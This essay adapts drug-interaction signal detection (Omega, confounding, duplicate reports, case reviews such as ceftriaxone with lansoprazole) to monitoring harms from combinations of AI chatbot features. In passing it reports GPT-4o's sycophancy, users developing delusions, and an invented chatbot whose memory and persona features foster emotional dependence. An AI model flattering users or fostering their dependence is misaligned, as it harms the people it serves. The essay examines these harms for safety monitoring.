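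People who report drug harms often fail to suspect one of the drugs in a combination. *Methodological Challenges in the Identification of Drug-Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting System* (Bai, 2025) examines atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle, and the HIV drugs ritonavir and lopinavir. Ritonavir slows the breakdown of atorvastatin, an interaction doctors know well. Between 2000 and 2019, the FDA received 180 reports of muscle disease that listed atorvastatin with one of these antivirals. Reporters marked atorvastatin as taken but not suspected in 153 of them and as interacting in two. A form limited to suspected causes would have missed most of these cases.

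An AI company can look for missing exposures by comparing reports filed inside the product, where software fills in the technical fields, with reports filed elsewhere. If the persona appears in 9% of the first group and 2% of the second, people filing elsewhere are probably leaving it out. The company can then exclude reports in which the persona is unknown. If that removes half the pair's reports, the lower limit would be 0.53, a little better than the 0.42 from treating "unknown" as "off". The ratio of observed to expected cases would also be correct again.

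Reports can also list two exposures that never coincided. Bai describes a machine-learning method that uses the start and end dates of treatment to check whether a patient took both drugs at once, but notes that the dates are often missing or wrong. For a chatbot, the equivalent mistake would be recording every feature enabled on an account instead of only those active in the conversation that went wrong.

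### Things that go together for another reason

In medicine, confounding often arises because doctors prescribe two drugs for the same illness and the illness causes the outcome. In an AI product, one kind of user may favour two features and also be more prone to the harm. Suppose that neither memory nor the persona has any effect on dependence, but lonely users like both:

| Features on | Reports from lonely users | Naming dependence | Reports from other users | Naming dependence |
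|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,000 | 88 | 78,000 | 312 |
| Memory only | 1,000 | 44 | 9,000 | 36 |
| Persona only | 1,000 | 44 | 7,000 | 28 |
| Both | 650 | 29 | 350 | 1 |

About 4.4% of lonely users' reports and 0.4% of other users' reports mention dependence, whichever features are on. But lonely users file 65% of the reports with both features on and only 2.5% of those with neither. Combining the two groups reproduces the company's original table exactly, including the lower limit of 0.77. Switching off the persona would help nobody, but the original table doesn't show that. If the company calculates the expected count for each group separately and adds the results, it gets 30, which equals the observed count.

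Confounding is common in real searches. An expert reviewed a sample of 100 drug associations for Harpaz and colleagues, and 9% seemed to be due to confounding. Noguchi and colleagues summarise another evaluation of the same method, in which 30% of the associations were confounded because doctors had given the drugs to treat the outcome. That evaluation also included a separate classification in which 35% were known interactions, so some associations may be in both groups.

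The same reversal of cause and effect could easily happen with software. Users who feel dependent on a chatbot may switch on break reminders, and a search would then find that the combination of the persona and break reminders is associated with dependence. Checking when users changed their settings would reveal the mistake.

#### Matching and other remedies

Nicholas Tatonetti, a bioinformatics researcher, and his colleagues used propensity matching to reduce confounding in TWOSIDES, a large collection of possible drug interactions. The method uses the other drugs and illnesses on a report to estimate how likely that report was to list a given pair of drugs. It then compares reports that list the pair with reports that were about as likely to list it but don't. In the chatbot example, the company would match its 650 lonely users who had both features on with 650 lonely users who didn't,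 and the excess of dependence would disappear.

Later checks supported some of the interactions that the group found, but many false signals remained after matching. *Improving Detection of Arrhythmia Drug-Drug Interactions in Pharmacovigilance Data* (Vilar, Lorberbaum and colleagues, 2015) examined 386 drug pairs that TWOSIDES linked to abnormal heart rhythms and that the researchers could check against a list of known interactions. Fourteen were on the list, about three times the proportion among all possible pairs, so the first screening had helped. Ranking the 386 by PRR helped much less. It placed a random known interaction above a random other pair 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did worse with other lists of known interactions. The researchers attribute the high false positive rates of such searches to "rampant confounding".

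Noguchi and colleagues also describe causal association rule discovery, which keeps a pair only if both drugs appear to lead to the outcome independently. When physicians judged 100 of its associations, 20% were known interactions, compared with 10% for Harpaz's method. Causal association rule discovery suits AI products less well because people often use features together, and a harmful pair could fail the test for that reason alone.

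All these remedies depend on what the reports contain, and no product records loneliness. A company might use conversation length as a rough substitute. But if the persona makes conversations longer, matching on length would remove part of a real effect.

### Publicity and suspicion

Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues show in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* that certain kinds of under-reporting do not distort an analysis based on reporting odds ratios. As with single drugs, distortion depends on whether people report the combination and the outcome together more readily than their other reporting habits predict.

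To see the difference, suppose that memory and the persona don't interact, so that 12 of the 1,000 reports on the pair name dependence. A newspaper article then makes some users three times as likely to report dependence:

| Who reports dependence more readily | Observed | Expected count | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36 | 35.9 | −0.47 |
| Everyone with memory on | 36 | 28.1 | −0.12 |
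| Only people with both features on | 36 | 12.3 | 1.04 |

An article about dependence on chatbots in general does not harm the search. An article about memory raises the pair's score without producing a signal, but one about the combination creates a false signal stronger than the original. Reporting would not have to triple to create a false signal, since an increase of two-thirds, from 12 cases to 20, is enough.

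Drug safety researchers use the term notoriety bias for the surge in reports that follows publicity. It can spread to similar drugs, which Noguchi and colleagues call the ripple effect. Bai's survey of earlier work rates notoriety bias as low in the FDA's reports but potentially large in a French database, so an AI company shouldn't assume that it will be small. The surge comes soon after a story appears, and the reports are often about harms that happened months before. The simplest check is to repeat the calculation using only reports that arrived before the story.

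#### Failures that make good posts

Complaints on social media have their own bias. Dai and colleagues note that GPT-4o's sycophancy was easy to demonstrate, often funny, and visible to almost everyone. Some users posted replies that they had deliberately provoked, which are weak evidence about ordinary use. Accounts of people developing delusions over weeks of conversation appeared on Reddit at about the same time, but OpenAI did not respond to them as quickly. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on the X timeline crudely added up complaints, whereas Reddit threads remained individual stories.

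A company that relies on viral posts to learn about failures will mostly hear about those that need no combination. A failure that needs an unusual pair of settings affects few people, and most readers who try to reproduce it will fail. Asking a random sample of users directly would give a fairer picture, but the sample would have to be large to include rare pairs.

### Signals hidden by other reports

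Masking occurs when many reports about something else raise the background rate used to judge a pair. Suppose a fault in the chatbot's voice mode prompts 2,000 reports of dependence from people who have neither memory nor the persona on. Among reports with neither feature on, the share naming dependence rises from 0.5% to 2.9%, which is higher than the share for memory or the persona alone. Omega raises any odds below the background to the background level, so the expected count for the pair rises from 12 to 29.3. The reports on the pair have not changed, but the lower limit falls to −0.48 and the signal disappears.

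A sudden rise in the background share is the warning sign of masking. Leaving out every report that lists voice mode would restore the original result. Noguchi and colleagues note that Bayesian logistic regression can also address masking by estimating the effects of many drugs at once.

Bai's main study shows how much the choice of reports can matter for a real interaction. In December 2021 the FDA authorised ritonavir for a new use, as part of the Covid-19 treatment Paxlovid. Bai calculated Omega for muscle disease with the antivirals and atorvastatin, before and during the pandemic, and against three comparison groups:

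| Comparison group | 2000–2019 | 2020–2023, without Paxlovid | 2020–2023, with Paxlovid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 0.66 | 1.50 | 0.29 |
| Statins (atorvastatin's drug class) | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Statins broken down by the same enzyme | −0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

Adding the Paxlovid reports reduced Omega from 1.50 to 0.29 when the comparison was with all drugs. These reports added 1,504 patients who took both drugs. Only 45 of them (3%) had muscle disease, compared with 62% of the other 516. Bai suggests that Paxlovid users' many reports of other complaints diluted the signal. The actual risk may also have been lower, since a course of Paxlovid lasts five days and people with HIV take their drugs for years. We can't tell from the reports alone which explanation is right.

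Restricting the comparison to statins is meant to reduce confounding, because people who take statins have similar illnesses. Before the pandemic, this restriction hid the interaction completely. Bai explains that every statin can damage muscle, so the contrast is smaller. Swings in reporting also affect a smaller comparison group more. An AI company that compared its companion persona only with other personas would face the same trade-off, and should calculate the result with and without that restriction.

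### Duplicates and campaigns

One harm can produce several reports if a patient, a doctor and a drug company each send one. The FDA's system also stores each update to a case as a new version. Bai says that all versions share a case number, so an analyst can keep just one. Reports from different senders, however, may have no such identifier in common. *Adverse events associated with incretin-based drugs in Japanese spontaneous reports* lists "extreme duplication" among the limitations of such data.

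Duplicate reports distort results for pairs more than for single exposures because pairs have smaller counts. Suppose the chatbot company has only 100 reports with both features on, two of which name dependence. The lower limit is −1.44, far below the level of a signal. If each of those two users complains three times, the count rises to six and the lower limit to 0.74, almost as high as for the original 30. Requiring at least three reports, the usual protection against very small numbers, wouldn't prevent this.

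Duplicate reports cause more error when they list many medicines. A report listing 30 medicines contains 435 pairs, and each duplicate adds a case to every pair. This may have affected Bai's pandemic figures. The reports on both drugs, excluding Paxlovid, listed an average of about 30 medicines each, and 62% named muscle disease, a surprising increase from 29% before 2020. Bai removed duplicate records and attributes the stronger signal to changes in prescribing and reporting, but it could also have come from several companies reporting the same few heavily medicated patients.

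An AI database would also receive reports from software. A monitoring script might file one for every failed request, so a single broken account could produce thousands. Automatic reports would have complete technical fields and many human reports would not, so a search that excluded incomplete reports could be left with mostly automatic ones. Dai and colleagues also mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with hostile reviews. A campaign against a named pair of features would look just like notoriety bias, except that the people reporting might never have used the features.

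Matching the wording of reports is a weak defence against duplicates, because a language model can rewrite one complaint in many ways. A session code is better because it lets the company count each session once, limit how much one account contributes to a pair, and check that the features were on. The company should also keep automatic reports separate and see whether human reports show the same pattern. An outside body that accepts anonymous reports can do fewer of these checks.

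### When a new version changes everything at once

A medicine's ingredients usually stay the same for years, while a single release may change an AI product's model, default settings and users. Dai and colleagues cite a study of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, in which mentions of therapy, companionship and emotional support seemed to grow substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Anyone comparing harms before and after the release would also be comparing different uses.

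Suppose the chatbot's second version makes every user more prone to dependence and also turns on memory and the persona by default:

| Features on | Version 1 reports | Naming dependence | Version 2 reports | Naming dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Memory only | 6,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Persona only | 4,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Both | 200 | 1 | 2,000 | 60 |

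The share naming dependence is 0.5% throughout version 1 and 3% throughout version 2, so the features make no difference within either version. But an analysis that ignored the version would find 61 cases for the pair against an expected 27.2. The lower limit would be 0.79, a false signal about as strong as the one at the start of this example.

A signal that begins on a release date may be an artifact of the release or a real interaction that the release introduced. To tell which, the analyst has to stratify by version, comparing users only with others on the same version. The expected counts are 1 in version 1 and 60 in version 2, which add up to the 61 observed.

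Stratifying leaves less data in each group. If the company divided its original 99,000 reports evenly among 50 versions, each would have 20 reports with both features on and, on average, 0.6 cases. No version could produce a signal by itself, so the company should add up the observed and expected counts across versions before calculating Omega. Even then, in about a fifth of the versions, nobody with only memory on would report dependence. Omega would replace those zeros with the background odds but leave the high values unchanged, so the total expected count would rise from 12 to between 14 and 15, and the lower limit would fall to about 0.5.

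The signal could disappear if the outcome were rarer, so it is better to group versions that share the relevant components. Another option is a mixed-effects regression, which lets the background rate vary between groups of reports while using all of them to estimate the effects of the exposures. The study of Japanese reports on incretin-based drugs used such a model to account for changes over time and for other medicines. No method can help if a release turns on both features for everyone, because that version has no users without the combination to serve as a comparison. Leaving one of the features off for a small random group would avoid the problem.

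### Too many papers from the same reports

Public databases and reusable software make disproportionality studies quick to produce. In recent years, drug safety researchers have complained about many near-identical papers that apply the standard formulas to one drug after another. They say these papers often have little clinical reason for the choice of drug and treat a reporting ratio as a measure of risk.

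Researchers can also create or hide a signal by choosing among many possible analyses. Bai registered the plan in advance, ran 15 comparisons with three methods each, and published all the results. Omega alone ranged from −0.56 to 1.54 for the same pair and outcome. An author who reported only one of these values could have claimed a strong interaction or none.

An international group of drug safety researchers published the READUS-PV reporting guideline in 2024. It asks authors to justify the study and explain how they defined drugs and outcomes, removed duplicates and chose the comparison group. It also asks them not to claim more than such data can support. A paper that follows the guideline can still be wrong, but readers are more likely to see why. A public database of AI reports would attract the same kind of paper, and language models could write them in bulk. Its operators should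 require anyone who publishes a signal to report similar details.

### Test pairs with known answers

An analyst can test a whole detection system, errors included, on pairs already known to interact and on control pairs known not to. The interacting pairs show how much the system misses, and the control pairs show how often it raises false alarms. Kontsioti and colleagues' large collection of both kinds of pairs serves this purpose for medicines. According to Bai, they have also used control pairs to adjust detection methods.

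The same adjustment would work for AI. Suppose a company applies Omega to 200 pairs of features that it is confident don't interact. The lower limit should be above 0 for about five of them by chance. If it is above 0 for 30, then confounding or uneven reporting is producing false signals, and the company can raise the threshold until only about five remain.

Harmless pairs are hard to identify. Vilar and colleagues began with 149 known interactions that affect heart rhythm, each listed in two reference databases, and treated every other pair of the same drugs as harmless. They looked up 372 of these supposedly harmless pairs in Drugdex, a commercial reference. Drugdex listed 164 of them as interacting in some way, but classed only ten of those interactions as well established. A score that combined six measures of drug similarity performed very well on the original list (0.87, where 0.50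 is guessing) but no better than chance on those ten (0.51). Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but anyone who tested the score only on the first list would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

Testing a method on known interactions can also make it look better than it is. Doctors may report these interactions more readily because they have heard of them, but a method gets no such help in finding an interaction that nobody suspects. For a similar reason, Bai doubts that controls drawn from clinical references suit databases shaped by reporting habits. A fairer test uses only reports that arrived before the interaction became known.

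No public set of test pairs exists for AI incident reports. A company could start its own with faults it has already explained. For example, a search of old Claude Code complaints should link forgetfulness to the combination of a faulty build and an hour of inactivity. For harmless pairs, engineers could choose features that share no code and have no plausible joint effect on the user, such as a colour theme and a currency setting.

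Past faults will be few, so the company could also plant artificial ones. It could add 20 invented cases to the real reports on a randomly chosen pair of features, delete one of the features from half of the invented cases, duplicate a few others, and see whether the search still finds the pair. Repeating this for several hundred pairs would show which of these errors hides the most signals in the company's data.

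## How drug safety checks a flagged combination

A flagged combination is only a reason to read some reports. Before a drug safety agency warns anyone, its staff choose which combinations to examine, read the individual cases and look for evidence outside the report database. Few combinations pass these checks. Most are dropped because the interaction is already known or the reports contain too little detail, not because anyone has shown that the two drugs are safe together.

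### Choosing what to read

Until 2014 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre chose which reports to review by disproportionality. It then switched to vigiRank, a score that also takes account of how good the reports are. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, illustrate it with eight invented reports on one drug and one outcome. The score uses five facts about them:

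- The outcome is disproportionately common with the drug.
- Three reports are nearly complete.
- Three arrived within the last three years.
- Three include a written account of the case.
- The reports come from four countries.

The model gives each fact a weight. In this example the five contributions total 2.00, and adding them to a fixed starting value of −3.45 gives −1.45. This is the logarithm of the odds, so it converts to a probability:

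Score = 1 / (1 + e^1.45) = 0.19

The highest possible score is 0.34. A drug with a disproportionate outcome but none of the other four features scores 0.023, about an eighth of the example's score.

All of this carries over to AI reports fairly easily. Completeness would mean that the technical fields are filled in, and recency would mean that reports have arrived since the latest release. A company could count separate customers instead of countries, which would lower the ranking of a pair whose reports all come from one angry customer.

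In its first real use, vigiRank selected 194 pairs of a drug and an outcome for initial review. Reviewers sent 18 of them to experts for closer review, and six (3.1% of the 194) became signals. Under the old system, 1,592 initial reviews between 2009 and 2013 had led to 215 closer reviews and 19 signals (1.2%). The improvement is encouraging, but with one fewer signal it would not have been statistically significant. The Centre had also changed its staff and review process in the meantime, although Caster and colleagues doubt that this explains the result.

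### The Uppsala trial of interaction screening

The Centre had already developed a similar model for drug pairs. Twenty-one pharmacists, doctors and data scientists tried to use it for routine work, mostly in September 2016 (Hult, Sartori and colleagues, 2020, *A Feasibility Study of Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Detection in Regular Pharmacovigilance*).

The model adds 0.6 points to a combination if Omega's lower limit is above 0, and 0.4 if the two drugs affect the same liver enzyme in a way that could cause an interaction. It also adds 0.6 for every report that marks both drugs as interacting, and 0.4 for every written account containing a word that begins with "interact". Details such as a patient recovering after stopping one of the drugs add further points. The points are log odds, so reporters' suspicions can easily outweigh the statistics. An Omega lower limit above 0 multiplies the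 odds by about 1.8, while five reports that mark both drugs as interacting multiply them by about 20.

Starting from 13.6 million reports, the team narrowed the list as follows:

| Stage | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Two drugs and an outcome that appear together in VigiBase | 7.4 million |
| Between 2 and 30 reports | 1.6 million |
| Highest scores | 50,000 |
| Serious outcome, at least two countries, a report in the last two years | about 20,000 |
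| Not already in reference works, and no problems such as a vague outcome | about 7,000 |
| At least three written accounts, or limited support in a reference database | about 3,000 |
| Reviewed by the team | 691, involving 407 drug pairs |
| Assessed in depth | 10 drug pairs |
| Published as signals | 3 drug pairs |

The team added the requirement for written accounts or outside support partway through. After about two days it had reviewed 129 combinations and found none worth assessing in depth.

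Of the 407 pairs, 157 turned out to be known interactions, even though software had already removed thousands of combinations for that reason. The team closed another 232 because the evidence was thin or unconvincing, because both drugs were known to cause the outcome separately, or because nobody could act on the finding (for example, if one drug had left the market). It kept eight under review to wait for more reports. Experts assessed the remaining ten in depth, then published three, closed six and kept one under review. They usually closed a pair because no individual case was strong or because the patients were taking several other drugs.

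The three published signals had different kinds of support:

- Ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, and enalapril, a blood pressure drug, had 16 reports of acute kidney injury, a positive Omega and a supporting study of patients.
- Rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, had only five reports of severe muscle breakdown. In three of them, the patient had taken rosuvastatin for months or years without trouble before starting ticagrelor.
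- Quetiapine and valproic acid, both used for bipolar disorder, had produced 50 separate statistical signals. Experts examined 20 cases involving muscle damage and reduced consciousness.

### Why agencies rarely screen for interactions

Hult and colleagues knew of no other organisation that routinely used statistical methods to screen its reports for interactions, although regulators and companies everywhere do so for single drugs. Their results suggest this is because screening for interactions takes a lot of work and finds few signals. The 407 pairs produced three signals (0.7%), a lower rate than either of the Centre's rates for single drugs. The initial review took up to 168 working days of specialists' time (21 people for eight days), or up to 56 days for each published signal, excluding the in-depth assessments.

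The question is also harder to answer from a report. In every pair that reached in-depth assessment, at least one drug was already known to cause the outcome alone. A patient on rosuvastatin who develops muscle damage might have developed it even without taking ticagrelor. To judge whether ticagrelor contributed, a reviewer needs to know when the patient started and stopped each drug, and many reports don't include these dates.

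Researchers can calculate Omega from the FDA's public files without any of this information, which probably helps explain why many papers have been published but little routine screening is done. Hult and colleagues expect those files to be less useful for detecting interactions than the in-house databases of regulators and drug companies, where individual reports contain more detail. The recent paper *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* starts with a single pair instead of searching broadly, and examines how soon the bleeding began and what happened when patients stopped a drug or took it again.

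The Uppsala trial doesn't show how many interactions the method missed. It may have missed many that nobody suspected, because the model calculated Omega only from reports that marked both drugs as suspected or interacting. A report from the imagined doctor of 1988, who marked terfenadine as suspect and ketoconazole as merely present, would not have counted. The limit of 30 reports also excludes larger problems, and Hult and colleagues call it arbitrary. They suggest scoring each pair of drugs across all outcomes at once, which would also have kept reviewers from seeing the pair quetiapine and valproic acid 50 times.

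At the same yield, an AI company that reviewed 20 pairs a month would confirm one about every seven months. It might do better, because its software can record when each feature was on.

### Paroxetine and pravastatin

At Stanford, Nicholas Tatonetti, whose group later built the TWOSIDES collection, and his colleagues linked the combination of paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, a cholesterol drug, to high blood sugar. No report on the pair mentioned high blood sugar, according to Stanford Medicine's *Dangerous side effect of common drug combination discovered by data mining* (2011). The researchers instead identified other complaints, such as fatigue, that tended to appear in reports on drugs known to disturb blood sugar. They then searched for the same pattern in reports on pairs of drugs not known to affect blood sugar. Four pairs matched, and they pursued the one that doctors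 prescribed most.

A similar search could suit AI products, whose users often describe the symptoms of a fault without knowing the cause. Claude Code's caching bug left reasoning missing, but the people affected complained of forgetfulness and repetition.

The researchers then checked medical records from three institutions. Among 135 people without diabetes, blood sugar was on average 19 mg/dl higher after they had started both drugs. Among 104 people with diabetes, it was 48 mg/dl higher. For comparison, doctors diagnose diabetes at a fasting level of 126 mg/dl. The researchers also gave the drugs to mice on a fatty diet. Neither drug alone raised the mice's blood sugar, but three weeks on both raised it from about 128 to 193 mg/dl.

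Other researchers didn't find the effect in the records of a medical group in California, even though the earlier evidence included a signal in reports, a change in patients and an experiment. They compared 65 people on the pair with 2,084 people on 19 other combinations of a statin and an antidepressant of the same type. After adjusting for age, sex, weight and diabetes, they found no significant difference in blood sugar.

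The two results don't strictly contradict each other. The Stanford group compared patients' blood sugar before and after treatment, while the later researchers compared people taking the pair with people taking similar drugs, which would hide any effect that those drugs share. Sixty-five patients is also a small group. Still, if this pair specifically raised blood sugar by an average of 19 to 48 mg/dl, the later researchers ought to have found some sign of it. The question remains open, yet the 2022 review *Statins and Antidepressants* repeats the warning that the pair may raise blood sugar. A company that tells its customers about a suspected combination should expect the warning to keep circulating even if the evidence for it weakens, and should attach a date and a status to it.

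### Ceftriaxone and lansoprazole

Tatonetti's later group at Columbia University had more success with ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, and lansoprazole, which reduces stomach acid. *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions* (Lorberbaum, Sampson and colleagues, 2016) describes how the group searched 1.8 million reports for pairs that might prolong the QT interval, a stage of the heartbeat that can lead to a dangerous rhythm when it lengthens. The search produced hundreds of suspect pairs, according to Lab Manager's *Dangerous Drug Interactions Uncovered with Data Science*. The group narrowed these to several dozen by checking them against 1.6 million heart tracings from 380,000 patients. It then began laboratory tests on the most widely used of the four pairs with the largest effects.

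Patients on ceftriaxone and lansoprazole had QT intervals up to 12 milliseconds longer, and were 1.4 times as likely to have an interval above 500 milliseconds, which doctors regard as dangerous. In the laboratory, the two drugs together blocked hERG, the heart channel that terfenadine also blocks, but neither drug blocked it alone.

The group also tested cefuroxime with lansoprazole, a pair it expected to be harmless. Cefuroxime is closely related to ceftriaxone, but nothing in the reports suggested that it interacted with lansoprazole. Neither the tracings nor the laboratory test showed a significant effect. This negative control matters because a faulty method, or a general tendency for patients on these kinds of drugs to have heart trouble, would probably have made cefuroxime look dangerous too.

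A longer QT interval is a warning sign and not itself an injury. *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death* looked for harm among 31,152 hospital patients in Ontario who received ceftriaxone with lansoprazole or another drug of its type. A dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest occurred in 3.4% of the lansoprazole group and 1.2% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 1.7 percentage points.

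The gap in deaths was much larger, at 7.4 points after adjustment. Even if every additional patient with a heart rhythm problem or cardiac arrest had died, 5.7 points would remain unexplained. Either hospitals failed to record many of these events or the lansoprazole patients were sicker in ways the adjustment missed. If they were sicker, the 1.7-point gap in recorded events is also somewhat doubtful. The study still advises against the combination, which is reasonable because doctors can choose another acid-reducing drug.

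Checking ceftriaxone by itself would not have revealed the problem. *Real-world evaluation of ceftriaxone-related safety events* found that emergencies were about as rare with ceftriaxone as with similar antibiotics. But in that health system, patients who needed an acid reducer received pantoprazole, so the study did not measure the risk of taking ceftriaxone with lansoprazole.

### Starting from published papers

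Candidates can also come from scientific articles instead of reports. *Discovering Severe Adverse Reactions From Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interactions* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2024) used language-processing software to search 160,321 articles for interactions that had caused severe reactions. It considered only drugs broken down by at least one of five liver enzymes, so every candidate had a plausible mechanism from the start. The search found 111 interactions, which the study then checked in the records of more than 3.4 million patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and in the national research programme All of Us.

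*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) reports that data from both groups of patients supported 17 of the 111 combinations. Nine of the 17 were missing from DrugBank, a large database that health workers use to check prescriptions. One of the nine was methadone with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which may dangerously slow breathing.

A related study, *Discovering clinical drug-drug interactions with known pharmacokinetics mechanisms* (2024), used the same two sources of records but took its candidates from FDA reports. Four disproportionality methods had 189 signals in common. The researchers tested 58 of the highest-ranked and confirmed five, or 9%, compared with 15% for the candidates from articles. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. An unconfirmed pair may still be unsafe, since even millions of records may contain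 few people who took both drugs.

The confirmed interactions also need some caution. Patients on both drugs were over 90% more likely to have the reaction than patients on one, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Study uses AI to cast light on harmful drug-drug interactions* (2024). Two strong but separate effects could produce nearly the same figure. If each drug alone made a reaction ten times as common, adding their separate effects would make it 19 times as common in patients on both, 90% more than in patients on one. The known enzyme mechanisms make a real interaction more likely, but the comparison with a single drug doesn't prove it.

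### Strokes after a booster and a flu vaccine

In late 2022 the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that monitors vaccines through health records, detected a possible rise in ischaemic strokes (caused by a blocked blood vessel) among people over 65 who had received Pfizer's updated Covid-19 booster. The signal was strongest in people who had received a flu vaccine on the same day that was either high-dose or adjuvanted (containing an ingredient that strengthens the immune response). US health agencies announced the signal in January 2023, and it weakened as more data came in, according to *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* (Xu, 2024).

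Several teams followed it up with self-controlled studies, which compare the weeks after a person's vaccination with other weeks in the same person's life. Anything that stays constant, such as sex or a chronic illness, cancels out. These are the results for Pfizer's booster from *Stroke Risk After COVID-19 Bivalent Vaccination Among US Older Adults* (2024), which covered 5.4 million people on Medicare, and from the Datalink's own later study, *Ischemic stroke after bivalent mRNA COVID-19 vaccination and influenza vaccination*. A value of 1 means no change in risk:

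| Study and period after vaccination | Booster | Flu vaccine | Both on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, days 22 to 42 | No significant rise | 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) | 1.20 (1.01 to 1.42) |
| Datalink, days 1 to 21 | 0.94 (0.63 to 1.41) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.10) | 1.15 (0.88 to 1.49) |

The Medicare data give no good evidence that the two vaccines interact. If the booster has no effect, we would expect the flu vaccine's 1.09 for both together, whether we add the risks or multiply them. The estimate for the pair is 1.20, but its interval easily includes 1.09. Any real excess might come from the flu vaccine.

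The Datalink study found no significant increase after either vaccine or after both, and its results for days 1 to 42 were similar. It can't rule out a small effect, but the original signal may well have been due to chance.

Xu studied 4,933 strokes in a Californian health system and found no increase in people over 65 who had both vaccines on the same day (a ratio of 0.75, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.19). Xu did find a new signal in people under 65 (a ratio of 2.13), one of two significant increases among 27 overlapping estimates for Pfizer's booster over 42 days. None of the younger patients who had a stroke in that period is known to have had the high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine, so this was not the combination that caused the original alarm.

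Researchers then read the medical charts of the 37 younger patients behind the new signal. Only 24 had actually had an ischaemic stroke. The estimate rose slightly to 2.34, but with fewer cases the interval widened to 0.97–5.65, so the result was no longer statistically significant.

### Checking a pair of AI features

The invented chatbot company has 30 reports of emotional dependence from people with both memory and the companion persona on, compared with an expected 12. Its reviewers should begin by reading the reports, as the Uppsala team did. They would remove duplicates, check that both features were in use and decide whether each person describes dependence or something else, such as annoyance at a subscription.

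Suppose they confirm 20 of the 30 reports. The expected count of 12 should then be reduced too, because the reports used to calculate it probably contain similar errors. If it stays at 12, Omega's lower limit drops from 0.77 to 0.08 and the signal almost disappears. Xu applied the same confirmation rate to strokes among people who had not received the updated booster, because there were too many charts to read. If the company does the same, the expected count falls to 8 and the lower limit is 0.64. Reading a random sample of the comparison reports, without telling the reviewers which features were on, would be safer still.

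Next, they need a mechanism they can test. They might suspect that memory lets the persona refer to intimate details from earlier conversations, which makes it feel like a real partner. If so, people whose stored memories contain only formatting preferences should not be affected. That group could serve as a control, as cefuroxime did for ceftriaxone. If they report dependence just as often as people with intimate details stored, the explanation is wrong, though the signal may still be real.

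Reviewers can then use timing to separate some of the cases. The most informative users had the persona for months without trouble and became dependent after memory was turned on, like the patients who added ticagrelor to rosuvastatin. A user who turned on both features on the same day is much less informative, and one who described dependence before memory was turned on isn't a case of the interaction.

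The effect of removing a feature is harder to interpret. If a drug is known to cause the harm alone, recovery after stopping it doesn't implicate the other drug. Hult and colleagues explain that to test for an interaction, the patient may need to stop only the drug suspected of adding it and stay on the one already known to be harmful. For the chatbot, each feature alone has a somewhat raised rate of dependence, so recovery after turning off either one could reflect that feature's own effect. Dependence may also take weeks to fade. The test works better for a technical fault, which should stop as soon as the user turns the feature off and return when they turn it back on.

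The last check needs data that did not produce the signal, such as later reports, usage records or a controlled experiment. *High-Throughput Computing to Detect Harmful Drug-Drug Interactions in Older Adults*, a 2025 research plan, proposes sorting flagged pairs by how much of this evidence already exists. When independent sources agree, the pair gets low priority for more research, because the next step may be to change the label or the guidelines. Pairs with conflicting evidence, or with little beyond a statistical signal, go on to a new study of patients.

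The company can act before that study is finished. Turning memory off by default for new users of the persona has few drawbacks and is easy to reverse, so a moderately convincing set of cases could justify it. Withdrawing the persona from everyone would need much stronger evidence. If the cases are too vague to justify either step, the company can keep the pair under review, provided that it decides now how many new reports would make it reconsider.

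## Using usage logs and experiments

Drug safety agencies compare reports with each other because they don't know how many people took each drug. An AI developer can count the users of each feature because its servers handle every session. It can also switch features on at random, which no agency can do with medicines that doctors are already prescribing. The strongest objection to borrowing these methods is that a company that can measure the rate of harm directly seems to have little need to estimate an expected count from complaints.

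The objection is largely right about exposures but much weaker about outcomes, because logs record which features were on but often don't record whether anyone was harmed.

### What a developer can count

Suppose the invented chatbot company knew which of its 10 million users became emotionally dependent during a month:

| Features on | Users | New cases | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7,000,000 | 700 | 1 |
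| Memory only | 1,500,000 | 300 | 2 |
| Persona only | 1,000,000 | 300 | 3 |
| Both | 500,000 | 450 | 9 |

The additive rule predicts 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 cases per 10,000 users with both features on, or 200 cases a month. The actual number is 450, which is 250 more than predicted. If the differences are causal, turning memory off for everyone who uses the persona would prevent 300 cases a month, because the rate for people with both features would fall from 9 to 3 per 10,000. Analysts can't calculate either figure from complaints, and the comparison doesn't depend on which users complain most readily.

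A cohort study is the safest way to build such a table. The company selects people who show no sign of dependence at the start of the month, groups them by the features they already have on, and follows them. This rules out the possibility that people turned memory on because they were already dependent. Confounding is still possible, since lonely users who like both features could produce the same table even if the features were harmless.

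Some exposures, such as living alone, appear only in what users write, and searching 10 million people's conversations for them would be expensive and intrusive. A case-control study needs far fewer people. The company takes all 1,750 cases and a random 7,000 users who did not become dependent. About 350 of those 7,000 will have both features on and 4,900 will have neither, so the odds ratio is

(450 / 350) ÷ (700 / 4,900) = 9.0

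This matches the full table but uses fewer than one in 1,000 users. Disproportionality analysis is much the same calculation with worse controls, because it compares people who reported the outcome with people who reported something else.

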